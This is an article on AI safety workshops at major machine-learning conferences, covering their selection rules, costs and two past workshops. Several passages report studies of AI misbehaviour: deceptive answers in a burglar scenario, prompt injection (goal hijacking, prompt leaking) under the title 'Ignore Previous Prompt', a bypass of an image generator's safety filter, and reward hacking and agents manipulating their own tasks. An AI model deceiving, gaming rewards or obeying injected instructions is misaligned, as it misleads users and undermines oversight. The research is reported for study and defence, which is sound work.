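# Safety workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR as venues for independent alignment research

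## How workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR work

NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) are the three leading academic conferences in machine learning, each held once a year. Conferences in this field fill the role that journals fill in most others. Researchers submit finished papers, other researchers review them, and the conference publishes the accepted ones in its proceedings, a permanent official record. This selective track is called the main conference.

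Each conference also hosts dozens of workshops, which are one-day meetings on a single topic. Volunteer organisers run them, write their own call for papers and recruit their own reviewers. Many workshops take short papers and early results, and accepted papers do not go into the conference's proceedings.

Workshops suit people who do independent alignment research. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. "Independent" here means done outside universities and AI companies, by nonprofits, individuals or people on fellowships, which are programmes of some weeks or months in which newcomers do supervised safety research and usually finish with a paper. These newcomers often have no department, no professor to vouch for them and no publications. A workshop offers them reviews from strangers, a chance to present a poster and a day with possible collaborators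 and employers. How hard it is to get in, who benefits, and how well a workshop paper indicates the quality of the research all depend on the workshop. But workshops share most of their procedures, which explain some of the answers.

### The main conference, for comparison

ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of the 24,661 papers submitted to its main conference, or 26.6%. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525, or 27.4%. The ICLR total includes 5,042 papers that were withdrawn, and ICLR accepted 39% of the papers that reached a decision. NeurIPS accepted 24.5% of submissions in 2025, when it received 21,575 papers, up from 9,467 in 2020, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025).

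Review at this scale is slow and fairly elaborate. Several reviewers score a paper, the authors reply in writing, and the two sides discuss it. An area chair, a senior reviewer who oversees a batch of papers, then considers the reviews and discussion and writes a recommendation. For ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews. NeurIPS set a full-paper deadline of 6 May for its 2026 main conference and promised decisions on 24 September, about twenty weeks later.

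The conference chooses which workshops to host. Each workshop's organisers recruit their own reviewers, who assess the submissions in three to five weeks.

### How a conference picks its workshops

To run a workshop, organisers submit a proposal of two or three pages, plus details about themselves. The proposal sets out the topic, the invited speakers, the schedule and why the subject deserves a workshop this year. NeurIPS also asks for a list of reviewers and, if the workshop has run before, how many papers it received and accepted and how many people attended.

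The conferences judge these proposals differently. NeurIPS invited 1,021 people to review proposals for 2026, recruited 353 of them, and assigned at least two to each proposal. ICLR used 74 reviewers, who wrote 417 reviews, at least three for every proposal. ICML used no outside reviewers. Its workshop chairs, Neu and Paquette, describe in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* how they did all the reviewing themselves. One of them read each proposal and rejected those with any shortcoming, such as unconfirmed speakers or a vague division of labour. They then grouped the remaining 70 or so by topic, read them all again and settled the final list over several video calls. They say some of their choices reflected their "personal taste as scientists".

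| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 | ICLR 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid proposals | 454 | 247 | 135 |
| Workshops accepted | 102 | 44 | 40 |
| Proposal acceptance rate | 22.5% | 17.8% | 29.6% |
| Main-conference paper acceptance rate | 24.5% (2025) | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Days from suggested paper deadline to last date for decisions | 31 | 21 | 30 |

Getting a workshop hosted is about as hard as getting a paper into the main conference, and much harder at ICML. Competition is also rising. ICLR received 122 proposals in 2025 and 151 in 2026, including invalid ones that it later removed, and ICML received about 150 in 2025. Both ICML and ICLR say venue space limits how many workshops they accept. NeurIPS could accept 102 only because its 2026 meeting is spread over Sydney, Paris and Atlanta.

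The proposal acceptance rate doesn't measure how selective workshops are about papers, because the conference judges a topic, a list of speakers and a team of organisers before anyone has submitted a paper. For NeurIPS 2026, proposals were due on 6 June and the suggested date for papers was 29 August. Each workshop's organisers and reviewers decide which papers to accept, so "accepted at a NeurIPS workshop" on a CV means that they accepted the work. The paper acceptance rate differs a lot between workshops and has been falling at some of the popular ones.

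The selection process shapes which safety workshops exist. In its call for proposals, ICML gives "AI Safety" as its example of a topic too broad to stand out, and recommends something like "Uncertainty Representation under Distribution Shifts" instead. It also warns that a first or second edition has better chances than a long-running series. NeurIPS and ICLR neither favour nor penalise workshops that belong to a series. When proposals overlap, NeurIPS might accept one or two on similar topics, while ICLR picks one and may then put the losing organisers in touch with the winners. These policies matter when many proposals cover the same topic. At ICML, at least 60 of the 247 proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, and Neu and Paquette accepted only a handful.

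Nobody can therefore count on a general AI safety workshop at a given conference in a given year, and no workshop on the 2026 NeurIPS or ICML lists is called simply that. What the lists have is a scatter of narrower titles. On a fairly generous reading of "safety-related", they include:

- **ICML, Seoul, 10 and 11 July:** Mechanistic Interpretability (working out what computations go on inside a neural network); Technical AI Governance Research; Pluralistic Alignment (aligning AI with people whose values differ); the Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond; Failure Modes in Agentic AI; the 2nd Workshop on Compositional Learning: Safety, Interpretability, and Agents; Trustworthy AI for Good.
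- **NeurIPS, Sydney, 11 and 12 December:** the Third Workshop on Agents in the Wild; Interpretability as a Science; Interpreting Agent Behavior; Who Verifies the Agents?; Trustworthy AI Evaluation; Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems.
- **NeurIPS, Paris, 12 and 13 December:** Foundations of Language Model Security; Trustworthy AI for Good.
- **NeurIPS, Atlanta, 12 and 13 December:** Interpretability for Discovery; Can We Trust the Judge? (on using language models to grade other models); Workshop on Child Safety in AI.

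ICLR announced its 2026 programme, held in Rio de Janeiro, by topic, including alignment and agentic systems. Organisers apply to each conference in turn. The Agents in the Wild series, for example, has its second edition at ICML in July and its third due at NeurIPS in December. Six of the eleven NeurIPS workshops are in Sydney, far from Berkeley and London, where much independent alignment research is done.

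### From call for papers to poster

Once a conference has accepted a workshop, the workshop's organisers publish a call for papers. They choose the topics, page limits and deadline, within a timetable that the conference sets. NeurIPS required workshops to tell authors the result by 29 September 2026, and warned that it might withhold free tickets from late workshops or cancel them. It only suggested a date for submissions. Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues point out in *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* that every extra day given to authors leaves reviewers with one day less.

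Authors submit through OpenReview, the website most machine-learning venues use to receive, review and display papers. NeurIPS requires its workshops to use it. Zamzmi and colleagues also ask organisers to recruit enough reviewers for each paper to get three reviews without anyone writing more than three. That works out to one reviewer per submission, so organisers who expect 200 papers need about 200 reviewers. On a specialised safety topic, they probably have to include doctoral students and people who have submitted papers. Three reviews per paper is a planning target, which the conference does not enforce for each paper.

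The organisers then decide which papers to accept, most as posters and a few as short talks. A NeurIPS workshop runs for seven to nine hours, with invited talks, contributed talks, panels and one or more poster sessions, where authors explain their work to visitors beside a printed summary. Zamzmi and colleagues criticise past proposals for including a dozen or more invited speakers, and ask for more time for contributed work and open discussion. Workshops receive modest material support, such as the room, microphones, panel table and poster tape that ICML provides.

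The poster session may well be the most useful part of a workshop for an author without contacts in the field. Three short reviews written in under a month are worth having, but it is hard to get several hours of questions from specialists any other way.

### The rules behind the bar

Several rules determine what kind of work ends up at a workshop, and the three conferences do not agree on all of them.

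Workshop papers at NeurIPS are non-archival, meaning that they do not appear in proceedings, so authors can present a half-finished result and still submit the work to a conference or journal. Reviewers can also accept a promising but thin paper without adding it to the permanent record. Non-archival papers can still be public. ICLR requires organisers to make all accepted papers public on OpenReview by the notification date, while NeurIPS lets organisers choose whether to provide access, on OpenReview or elsewhere. ICML's call for proposals has no rule on archival status, so authors need to check the individual workshop's call.

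Workshops also limit work that has already been published. Zamzmi and colleagues rule out papers published at other machine-learning conferences, and they do not want work from the main NeurIPS conference repeated in a workshop, even in an invited talk. Araujo, Dieng and colleagues are less strict in *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, where they write that a workshop should not "primarily" be a venue for published work, which leaves room for some. These limits keep places free for newer work. They also mean that the strongest safety papers of a given year are often missing from the workshop programme because the main conference has already accepted them, which is one reason to be careful when comparing workshop papers with main-conference papers.

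The conferences differ more on conflicts of interest. For 2026, NeurIPS bars organisers from submitting papers to their own workshop, and also bars anyone who has a personal conflict of interest with them. Zamzmi and colleagues give the example of an organiser's PhD student or postdoc. ICLR has no such ban. Araujo and colleagues require only that organisers take no part in assessing submissions from their own organisation, which NeurIPS also requires. Both conferences forbid organisers to give talks at their own workshop. ICML's call does not cover organisers' papers.

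The NeurIPS rule could particularly affect alignment research, because the field is small and the people best placed to organise a workshop tend to supervise newcomers. The guidance does not mention fellowships, but a fellow whose mentor is an organiser seems to be in the same position as a PhD student whose supervisor is one. If organisers read it that way, a senior researcher who agrees to run a NeurIPS workshop closes it to their own trainees. The rule helps whoever later has to judge the paper, because acceptance at a 2026 NeurIPS workshop should at least not be a favour from the author's own supervisor. ICLR workshops can accept a paper by an organiser's student, provided somebody else assessed it.

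Of the three conferences, ICLR does the most to include outsiders. In 2023 it set up a separate track for two-page "tiny papers", aimed at under-represented, under-resourced and beginning researchers who might not have the means to produce a full conference paper. It ran the track again in 2024, then moved it into the workshops because, according to ICLR's *Tiny Papers in 2025*, they already had much the same aim. For 2026, Araujo and colleagues list a short-paper track under hard requirements but only "encourage" each workshop to have one. They want it to reach authors "outside the ML conference publication circuit", which includes most people in safety fellowships.

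ICLR's examples of suitable work for its short track include trying out a simple new idea, proving a small, self-contained theorem, adding an experiment to a published paper or reanalysing its results, and looking at earlier work from a new angle. One person can do any of these in a couple of months without much computing power. ICLR does not allow AI-generated papers in the short track, but authors may use AI as an aid. NeurIPS encourages workshops to take submissions "of varying lengths and scopes" but has no equivalent scheme, and ICML's call does not mention short papers.

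### What it costs an unaffiliated author

Submitting a workshop paper costs little except time, but the time can catch people out. Every author needs an OpenReview profile. The site activates accounts quickly for people with an email address from a university or other recognised institution, and moderators check the rest by hand. ICLR's *Call for Workshops* for 2027 warns that a new account "may take two weeks or longer". A researcher who finishes a project a week before the deadline and only then signs up with a private address may simply miss it. (The next such date is close: ICLR suggests 1 February 2027 as the submission deadline for its 2027 workshops.)

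The larger costs come with acceptance, because all three conferences now run their workshops in person. NeurIPS allows each workshop at most one hour of remote presentation, and only for unforeseen emergencies. ICML allows virtual talks in special circumstances, such as a denied visa, and asks organisers to put the workshop's contents online. Araujo and colleagues suggest that organisers put up posters or show recorded videos for authors who cannot come, but only in exceptional circumstances. An author who cannot afford the trip does not clearly fall under any of these exceptions.

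People can attend the workshops without paying for the whole week. ICLR sold one-day passes for its 2026 workshops, and NeurIPS sells workshop tickets separately from conference tickets in each of its three cities. The price depends on the attendee's status. ICLR gives the student rate to full-time students and to anyone who was a student when they submitted an accepted main-conference or workshop paper. In 2024, NeurIPS offered an academic rate to people whose expenses were paid by a university or a nonprofit research institute. Staff at an alignment nonprofit could qualify under that wording, but people living on savings or a personal grant, who have the least money behind them, apparently could not.

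People who can afford to attend are no longer guaranteed a ticket. ICML's general registration sold out for the first time in 2026, when 20,456 people attended in person. For its December meeting, NeurIPS reserves one registration for each accepted workshop paper, valid only in the workshop's host city and only if the organisers upload their list of papers on time. Other co-authors must register with the general public, first come, first served, and then join a waiting list once tickets run out. Public sales for Sydney and Atlanta opened on 3 September, but workshops had until 29 September to announce their decisions, so the other co-authors on a fellowship paper had to buy tickets before they knew the outcome or risk ending up on the waiting list.

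Travel is usually the biggest expense, and the conferences mostly do not pay for it. ICLR offers the most relevant help. Its 2026 assistance programme was explicitly open to workshop and tiny paper authors. Successful applicants could have registration, up to six nights in a hotel, or both paid in advance, or they could pay their own expenses and claim back between $400 and $1,500, waiting up to eight weeks after the conference for the money. ICLR supported 250 people in 2025. It gives priority to student authors and to contributors from under-represented groups and regions, so a self-funded researcher in California who is no longer a student can apply but has lower priority.

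NeurIPS supports more people, nearly 1,000, with free registration, a week's hotel stay or both, but it does not pay for flights. ICML gives each workshop five free tickets, which usually go to the invited speakers, and ICLR will give each workshop four in 2027. Neither NeurIPS nor ICML funds travel for workshop speakers, so an organiser who wants to bring in someone from a small nonprofit has to raise the money elsewhere.

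Some companies also support attendance. *Apply For the NeurIPS Grant*, from the trading firm Citadel Securities, advertises support for attending the Sydney meeting, and applicants agree that the firm may include them in its future recruiting.

Getting a workshop paper reviewed costs little, but attending the conference so that people see the work is expensive. A fellowship or employer that pays for flights removes most of the difference. Without that funding, an author can have a paper accepted and receive three reviews without discussing the work with anyone.

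### One paper, two venues

Because workshop papers are non-archival, researchers often send the same work to a workshop and a main conference at about the same time. This practice, called parallel submission, is easy to confuse with dual submission, which is sending one paper to two archival venues at once. Conferences forbid dual submission. NeurIPS, for instance, does not let authors submit a paper to its main track and its position-paper track at the same time.

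*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana et al., 2024), from AE Studio, a software consultancy with an alignment research team, is a good example. It proposes a way of training language models to deceive less. The idea comes from neuroscience, where some studies link empathy to an overlap between how the brain represents oneself and other people. The researchers run a model on a text about itself and on a matching text about someone else. They record its activations at a chosen layer each time, compute the mean squared difference between the two sets, and adjust the model to reduce that difference.

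To test the result, the researchers ask the model to imagine that it is in a house with a burglar, Bob, and that both want an expensive item in one of the rooms. Bob asks which room it is in, and the answer counts as deceptive if it points him to the wrong one. In the workshop version, training cut deceptive answers from 95.2% to 15.9% in Mistral 7B, a small open model. A large effect on a narrow test like this is fairly typical of workshop papers.

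One team submitted a paper to the main conference of ICLR 2025 on 27 September 2024 and to the Safe Generative AI workshop at NeurIPS 2024 on 13 October. A reader of *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a blog that selects new safety papers, noticed the two dates and asked in the comments whether this was allowed. The reader was told "This is normal", since conferences require only that the work has not gone to another archival venue. The reader was also told that researchers sometimes use several workshops at once, partly to reach a more specialised audience and partly to get more people to see the paper.

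The workshop accepted the self-other overlap paper and gave it a talk. Carauleanu, de Lucena and colleagues (2025) write in *Reducing LLM deception at scale with self-other overlap fine-tuning* that they "presented orally" there. ICLR does not seem to have accepted the paper. Their post dates from March 2025, after ICLR had sent out its decisions, and mentions only the workshop, and AE Studio's own page still cites the paper as a preprint. It is unclear whether the reviewers rejected it or the authors withdrew it first. Both outcomes were common that year. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 Venue Overview* counts 4,911 rejections, 2,993 withdrawals and 3,703 acceptances among 11,672 submissions.

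If that reading is right, two groups of reviewers looked at much the same work within a few months, and only the workshop's accepted it. This is roughly what one would expect, since the workshop reviewers were judging whether the idea deserved discussion among people interested in safe generative models, while the main conference reviewers were judging whether the paper was complete and convincing enough for the permanent record. The authors still benefited from the workshop, because they gave their talk in December 2024, before ICLR had made its decision.

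The timing is less convenient when both venues belong to the same conference. In 2026 the suggested deadline for NeurIPS workshops was almost four weeks before the main conference announced its decisions on 24 September, so an author who wanted a fallback had to submit to the workshop without knowing whether they would need it. Workshops had to send their own decisions by 29 September, which gave organisers five days to find out which of their submissions the main conference had accepted, since the rule against showing the same work twice excluded those from the workshop.

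Parallel submission makes a paper harder to cite because several versions circulate under one title. On AE Studio's page for the paper, Carauleanu and colleagues report that deceptive answers from Mistral 7B fell from 73.6% to 17.2%, whereas another version gives a fall from 95.2% to 15.9%. The page also adds two larger models, in which the rate fell from 100% to 9.3% and to 2.7%. The rate for Mistral 7B falls in both versions, but the starting point differs by more than twenty percentage points. A main-conference paper has an official final version that settles which number to use, but a non-archival paper may not, so a citation has to specify the version as well as the title.

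## Safe ML at ICLR 2019 and ML Safety at NeurIPS 2022

No workshop on the 2026 NeurIPS or ICML lists is simply about AI safety, but two earlier workshops came close: Safe ML at ICLR in May 2019 and ML Safety at NeurIPS in December 2022. Their organizers tried to cover the whole field in a day and to draw attention to long-term safety at a conference where few people worked on it. Long-term safety research is about AI systems far more capable than current ones, especially whether they would pursue goals their designers never intended. Near-term research deals with faults in existing systems, such as biased decisions or mistakes on unusual images.

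The 2019 organisers hoped that the two groups of researchers would discover problems in common. The 2022 organisers offered money to authors who explained how their work related to existential risk, the danger that AI kills everyone or permanently wrecks humanity's prospects.

### Safe ML in New Orleans

ICLR 2019 was the first ICLR to have workshops on separate topics instead of a single track for all workshop papers. One organiser of its Safe ML workshop was Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Krakovna (2019) writes in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that a main goal was to bring the near-term and long-term communities together. ICLR's official description, *Safe Machine Learning*, also gives the aim of making attendees more aware that a positive impact "does not come for free".

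The organisers divided the subject into three areas, following a scheme that Ortega and colleagues had published in 2018:

- **Specification** means defining what a system is for. It includes reward hacking, where a system scores well on its reward as written without doing what the designers wanted, and also unwanted side effects, learning people's preferences, and fairness.
- **Robustness** means designing a system to withstand disturbances. It includes adapting to changed conditions, proving properties of a system mathematically, avoiding very bad performance in the worst case, and exploring safely during training.
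- **Assurance** means monitoring and controlling a system. It includes interpretability, privacy and interruptibility, which is whether people can reliably stop a system that would earn less reward if they did.

Each area is relevant to both communities. Specification, for example, includes research on prejudice in lending decisions and on the risk of a future agent gaming its objective. A mainstream researcher could therefore attend the workshop without having any opinion about superhuman AI.

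Each area had one invited and one contributed talk. Dylan Hadfield-Menell spoke on formalising value alignment. Ian Goodfellow, well known for his work on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a model fail), asked researchers to consider attackers who do more than add a little noise to an image. Cynthia Rudin argued that a model can be interpretable without losing accuracy. The contributed talks were on agents that change their own task, a search for surprising failures such as agents that cannot find the goal in a simple maze, and why training against adversarial examples makes a network's gradients easier to interpret.

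About 100 people attended. Krakovna's account of the panel discussions has the best evidence on whether the two communities had much to share. The panellists agreed that interpretability helps with every safety problem. They also saw a link between adversarial examples and value alignment, because an agent that games its reward has in effect found an adversarial example for the reward function. The discussions also included a warning that although near-term and long-term problems often look alike, a solution to the near-term one may not be general enough for the long-term one. If that is right, even a large number of papers on adversarial examples could contribute little to value alignment.

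The Safe ML workshop accepted 35 papers, of which 14 were on adversarial examples and only five on long-term safety or value alignment. The other 16 covered interpretability (five), safe reinforcement learning (three), other kinds of robustness (three), fairness (two), verification (two) and privacy (one). Krakovna traces the imbalance to the submissions. Half of the near-term submissions were on adversarial examples, as were 14 of the 30 near-term papers accepted. Organizers can choose which speakers to invite, but the papers they receive depend on who is already doing research and looking for somewhere to present it.

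The terms were easy for newcomers. The organisers recommended four pages and accepted up to eight, allowed parallel submission, published no proceedings, and used double-blind review. Decisions came three weeks after the extended deadline. The workshop's website names more than 40 people who seem to have been its reviewers, including Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving of OpenAI, Jan Leike and Tom Everitt of DeepMind, and Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave of Berkeley. Few groups in 2019 would have been better qualified to assess an alignment paper. The field was small enough that two of those listed, Leike and Gillian Hadfield, were also authors on long-term papers that the workshop accepted.

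### The five long-term papers

David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj of the Mila institute in Montreal wrote *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift* with Shane Legg and Jan Leike of DeepMind. It concerns meta-learning, where one learning process adjusts another according to how well it does over time. An agent trained this way can do better by making its future tasks easier. Krakovna's example is a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee. If the robot wakes the owner early, the owner will nearly always want coffee. The researchers produced this behaviour in experiments and showed a way to prevent it.

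Ryan Carey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* A quantilizer is an agent that deliberately stops short of maximising its reward. It starts from a base distribution of actions, for instance what a human would do, and ranks the actions by expected reward. It keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the base probability, then picks among those at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was at the start, which gives a guarantee:

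expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution

This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought to put into the reward. With q = 0.1, the agent does on average at most ten times as much harm as the human it starts from. At q = 1 the agent simply imitates the human, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary reward maximiser.

Carey tested whether the middle of that range works well in practice. He modified three standard environments (a car that has to climb a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball video game) so that the agent could cheat by exploiting a difference between the reward it saw and the true reward. In all three, the quantilizer avoided cheating and earned more true reward than either imitation or ordinary reinforcement learning.

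Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit in Berkeley, wrote *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. It is a theoretical paper about regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. If regret grows more slowly than time, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, and in that sense the agent has learned its task. A trap is a state after which the agent keeps losing reward at a constant rate however much it learns, so its regret grows linearly.

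Traps are a problem for any agent that learns by trial and error, because it may have to fall into one to discover it. Many proofs in reinforcement learning assume that there are no traps or that the agent can start again. Kosoy's algorithm lets an external advisor choose some of its actions, and she proved that its regret grows less than linearly with time even when the environment has traps. This is a natural way to think about an AI system that might do something irreversible, although the proof covers only finite sets of states, actions and hypotheses about the environment.

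Zac Kenton, Angelos Filos, Yarin Gal and Owain Evans, all at Oxford, wrote *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. They trained agents on small grid-shaped worlds, varied how many worlds each agent saw in training, and counted catastrophes in new ones. Combining several models helped, as did training a separate classifier to recognise and block catastrophic actions. The two methods traded off safety and performance differently.

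In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark of OpenAI propose that governments require AI developers to buy regulatory services from private firms, which would compete for the business under government oversight. They hope private regulators could work across borders and keep up with the technology better than a government agency. The paper has no experiments or theorems.

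Krueger, Maharaj and Leike released a longer version of their paper in 2020, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, which applies the argument to content recommendation systems, which may learn to change their users' tastes. Hadfield and Clark returned to their proposal in 2023 with *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance*. The papers by Carey, Kosoy and the Oxford group do not seem to have been revised or expanded. None of the four technical papers seems to have appeared at a main conference.

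Several of the near-term papers on the workshop's list, *Accepted Papers*, later appeared at major conferences. Dan Hendrycks, Kimin Lee and Mantas Mazeika's paper on how pre-training improves robustness appeared at ICML the following month. Hadi Salman and colleagues' paper on the limits of a common verification method appeared at NeurIPS that December, and Gavin Weiguang Ding and colleagues' paper on adversarial training appeared at ICLR in 2020.

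The long-term papers were not necessarily worse. Adversarial robustness had standard datasets, agreed measures of success and many reviewers who knew them, whereas reviewers of a paper on quantilizers first had to be convinced that the problem was real. The long-term papers also had fewer authors. Only three of the workshop's 35 papers had a single author, and two of those were Carey's and Kosoy's. Finishing a main-conference paper alone is a lot of work, and it may not have seemed worthwhile to people whose readers were mostly elsewhere. Krakovna notes that the *Alignment Newsletter*, a regular digest for people in the field, had already summarised Kosoy's paper and Hadfield and Clark's.

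Kosoy was the only one of the twelve authors who worked outside a university or an AI company. So although the workshop gave long-term safety a place at ICLR, it did little for independent alignment research in 2019, when there was not much of it to accept.

### ML Safety, three and a half years later

In 2022, the NeurIPS workshop chairs, Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, accepted 63 of 106 proposals, or 59%, compared with 22.5% in 2026. ML Safety was one of 15 accepted workshops that they scheduled online, on 9 December. Participants didn't have to pay for flights, but they couldn't discuss posters in person.

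NeurIPS lists five organisers for ML Safety: Hendrycks, Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini. Four of them had been involved in Safe ML. Krakovna had co-organised it, Hendrycks and Carlini had papers there, and Carlini and Steinhardt were on what appears to be its list of reviewers. Hendrycks, the lead organiser, also directed the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a new nonprofit in San Francisco.

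The 2022 organisers replaced the 2019 scheme with four areas. Robustness was much as before, with more emphasis on adversaries and highly unusual situations. Monitoring meant detecting misuse and discovering functions that nobody intended a model to have. It included interpretability and Trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a network shows only under certain conditions. Alignment meant building models that represent and safely pursue human values, which are difficult to specify. It also included stopping agents from adopting harmful intermediate goals and making them corrigible, that is, willing to accept correction.

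The new area, systemic safety, covered the use of machine learning to reduce risks in how people and institutions handle AI, for example by defending against cyberattacks, helping public servants make better decisions or making cooperation easier. Papers in this area did not have to make any particular model safer.

The 2019 scheme included fairness and privacy, but the 2022 descriptions mention neither. Researchers interested in those subjects could attend Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning, a workshop that overlapped with ML Safety on the same day. Safe ML had tried to bring the near-term and long-term communities together, but by 2022 part of the near-term community had its own workshop.

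The organisers announced ML Safety as, to their knowledge, the first workshop at a top machine-learning conference to emphasise existential risk and discuss it explicitly. The claim is correct when compared with two earlier workshops on related topics, though it depends on the word "explicitly". *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, at NeurIPS 2016, was described as a workshop on robustness, adaptation, monitoring and systems that recognise when they may be wrong. Its examples of high-stakes uses were self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants. Safe ML went further and accepted papers on value alignment, but its official description refers to problems that may get worse "as our systems become more advanced" and does not mention extinction or anything like it.

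Oddly, the official NeurIPS description of ML Safety does not mention existential risk either. It says that "long-term and long-tail safety risks" will grow in importance, where long-tail risks are unlikely but very severe. The organisers mentioned existential risk explicitly in the announcement they posted for people who already worried about AI. They evidently thought the two audiences needed different wording, which suggests that the subject was still a little embarrassing at NeurIPS in 2022.

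### The papers and the winners

The workshop offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for papers that explained their relevance to existential risk. This was a lot for a workshop but not for AI safety that autumn. The ML Safety Newsletter advertised it alongside competitions offering $625,000 for forecasting world events with machine learning, $250,000 for finding tasks on which larger language models do worse, $100,000 for models that recognise morally ambiguous situations, and $50,000 for detecting Trojans.

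AE Studio's *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous* reports that the workshop accepted more than 100 papers, about three times as many as Safe ML, and that ten received a best paper award. If the organisers spent the full amount, the awards averaged $5,000 per winning paper. AE Studio does not give the number of submissions, so it is hard to judge how selective the workshop was. An award meant more than acceptance, since fewer than one in ten accepted papers received one.

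The newsletter *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*, published on the day of the workshop, highlights about fifteen of the papers, on a wide range of topics. One found a circuit, a small set of connected components, that a language model uses to identify which person in a sentence is the indirect object. Another showed how to get around the image generator Stable Diffusion's safety filter, which blocked only 17 concepts. A third found that reading a debate does not help people answer questions better, a result directly relevant to a proposal for supervising advanced AI by having two systems argue and a human judge. Other papers dealt with malware detection, scaling laws, and content policy at the level of countries, companies and individuals.

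*All's Well That Ends Well*, by Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford's computer science department, won a best paper award. It deals with side effects, such as a robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it not to. A designer cannot list every side effect in advance. An alternative is to penalise the agent according to how much it changes the world, but a crude penalty can also discourage it from doing its job. According to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*, the paper's measures of change prevent side effects while still letting the agent complete its task. Skalse and Abate had a second paper at the workshop, on tasks that no reward function can express, such as always being able to return to the starting point.

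Another award, for adversarial robustness, went to Perez and Ribeiro (2022) of AE Studio, the consultancy that later produced the self-other overlap paper. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, they attacked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, through the text that users type into applications built on it. An attacker's text could make the model abandon its assigned task for another (goal hijacking) or reveal the developer's instructions (prompt leaking). Perez and Ribeiro built a tool, PromptInject, that assembles such attacks systematically, and found that simple handwritten ones worked.

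The Oxford authors had a department, a supervisor and a research group, and would have found another venue. Perez and Ribeiro worked at AE Studio, a software company with no standing in academic machine learning, and were early to study a problem that soon became one of the main security concerns with language models. AE Studio still lists the award directly under the paper's title. A named prize at a NeurIPS workshop probably mattered more to an outside group than its share of the money.

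### Paying authors to discuss existential risk

The separate $50,000 was the unusual part of the workshop because it was for explaining why a paper mattered. Conferences often give prizes for good papers, and interpretability workshops have since done so too. The paper could be about almost anything within the four areas, but the organisers required the explanation to engage with existing arguments for existential risk or existing strategies for reducing it.

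Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) had laid out the reasoning a few months earlier in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They complain that AI research has no systematic discussion of how to manage unlikely but extreme risks, and they provide a guide to analysing them. The guide covers methods that engineers use to make hazardous systems safer today, then strategies for influencing the safety of future systems, and finally the balance between safety and general capabilities. The last part is a demanding test for many safety papers, because a technique that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable, and an author who claims to reduce existential risk ought to say which effect is larger.

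One argument for the prize is that it made existential risk a normal subject. A doctoral student in 2022 had good reasons to leave it out of a paper, since reviewers might find it eccentric and it took up space. The prize and the workshop gave the student a reason to include it, because the organisers had asked for the discussion. This is plausible but nearly impossible to check, because ChatGPT came out nine days before the workshop. It had more than a million users within five days, as *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety* mentions, and people who had never heard of NeurIPS were soon arguing about the dangers of AI. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many other leading researchers signed a CAIS statement that named extinction as a risk. Existential risk would have become a normal subject even without the workshop's $50,000 in prizes.

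The prize is easier to defend as a reward for clear reasoning. The 2019 panel's warning that near-term solutions might not carry over to long-term problems applies to most of what both workshops accepted. That warning is easy to ignore when writing a paper on adversarial images, but less so when the author has to explain the connection to existential risk. For Perez and Ribeiro's paper, a good analysis would have to explain how an attack that makes GPT-3 print the wrong sentence relates to a system that pursues its own goals against everyone's wishes. Perhaps the connection is that companies will deploy models they cannot control, or perhaps there isn't much of one. Either answer would help a reader decide what to work on.

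However, an author could write such an analysis after finishing the research. Someone with a completed paper on image classifiers could add two pages on existential risk and compete for the money without changing any experiments. The prize would then reward framing. People would also learn which framing wins money, and readers could no longer tell whether the authors believe what they wrote. Even without the prize, it can be hard to tell how much a label means. Perez and Ribeiro describe PromptInject as an alignment framework and say that their attacks leave GPT-3 "misaligned", where a security researcher would probably say that the attacks work. They may have thought of it as alignment all along, or chosen words that suited the venue.

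The incentive also favoured one side. The ML Safety Newsletter says the money was for papers that discuss how they relate to "the reduction of catastrophic or existential risks". It is hard to see how a sceptic could compete on those terms, though the organisers' other wording, about engaging with existing arguments, would presumably let a sceptic compete by rebutting them. A contest advertised in the same issue handled this better, because it gave entrants a reason to disagree with the funder. The FTX Future Fund, a large funder of AI safety until its parent company collapsed that November, offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that would inform its basic assumptions about the future of AI, and said that it wanted intense outside scrutiny of them.

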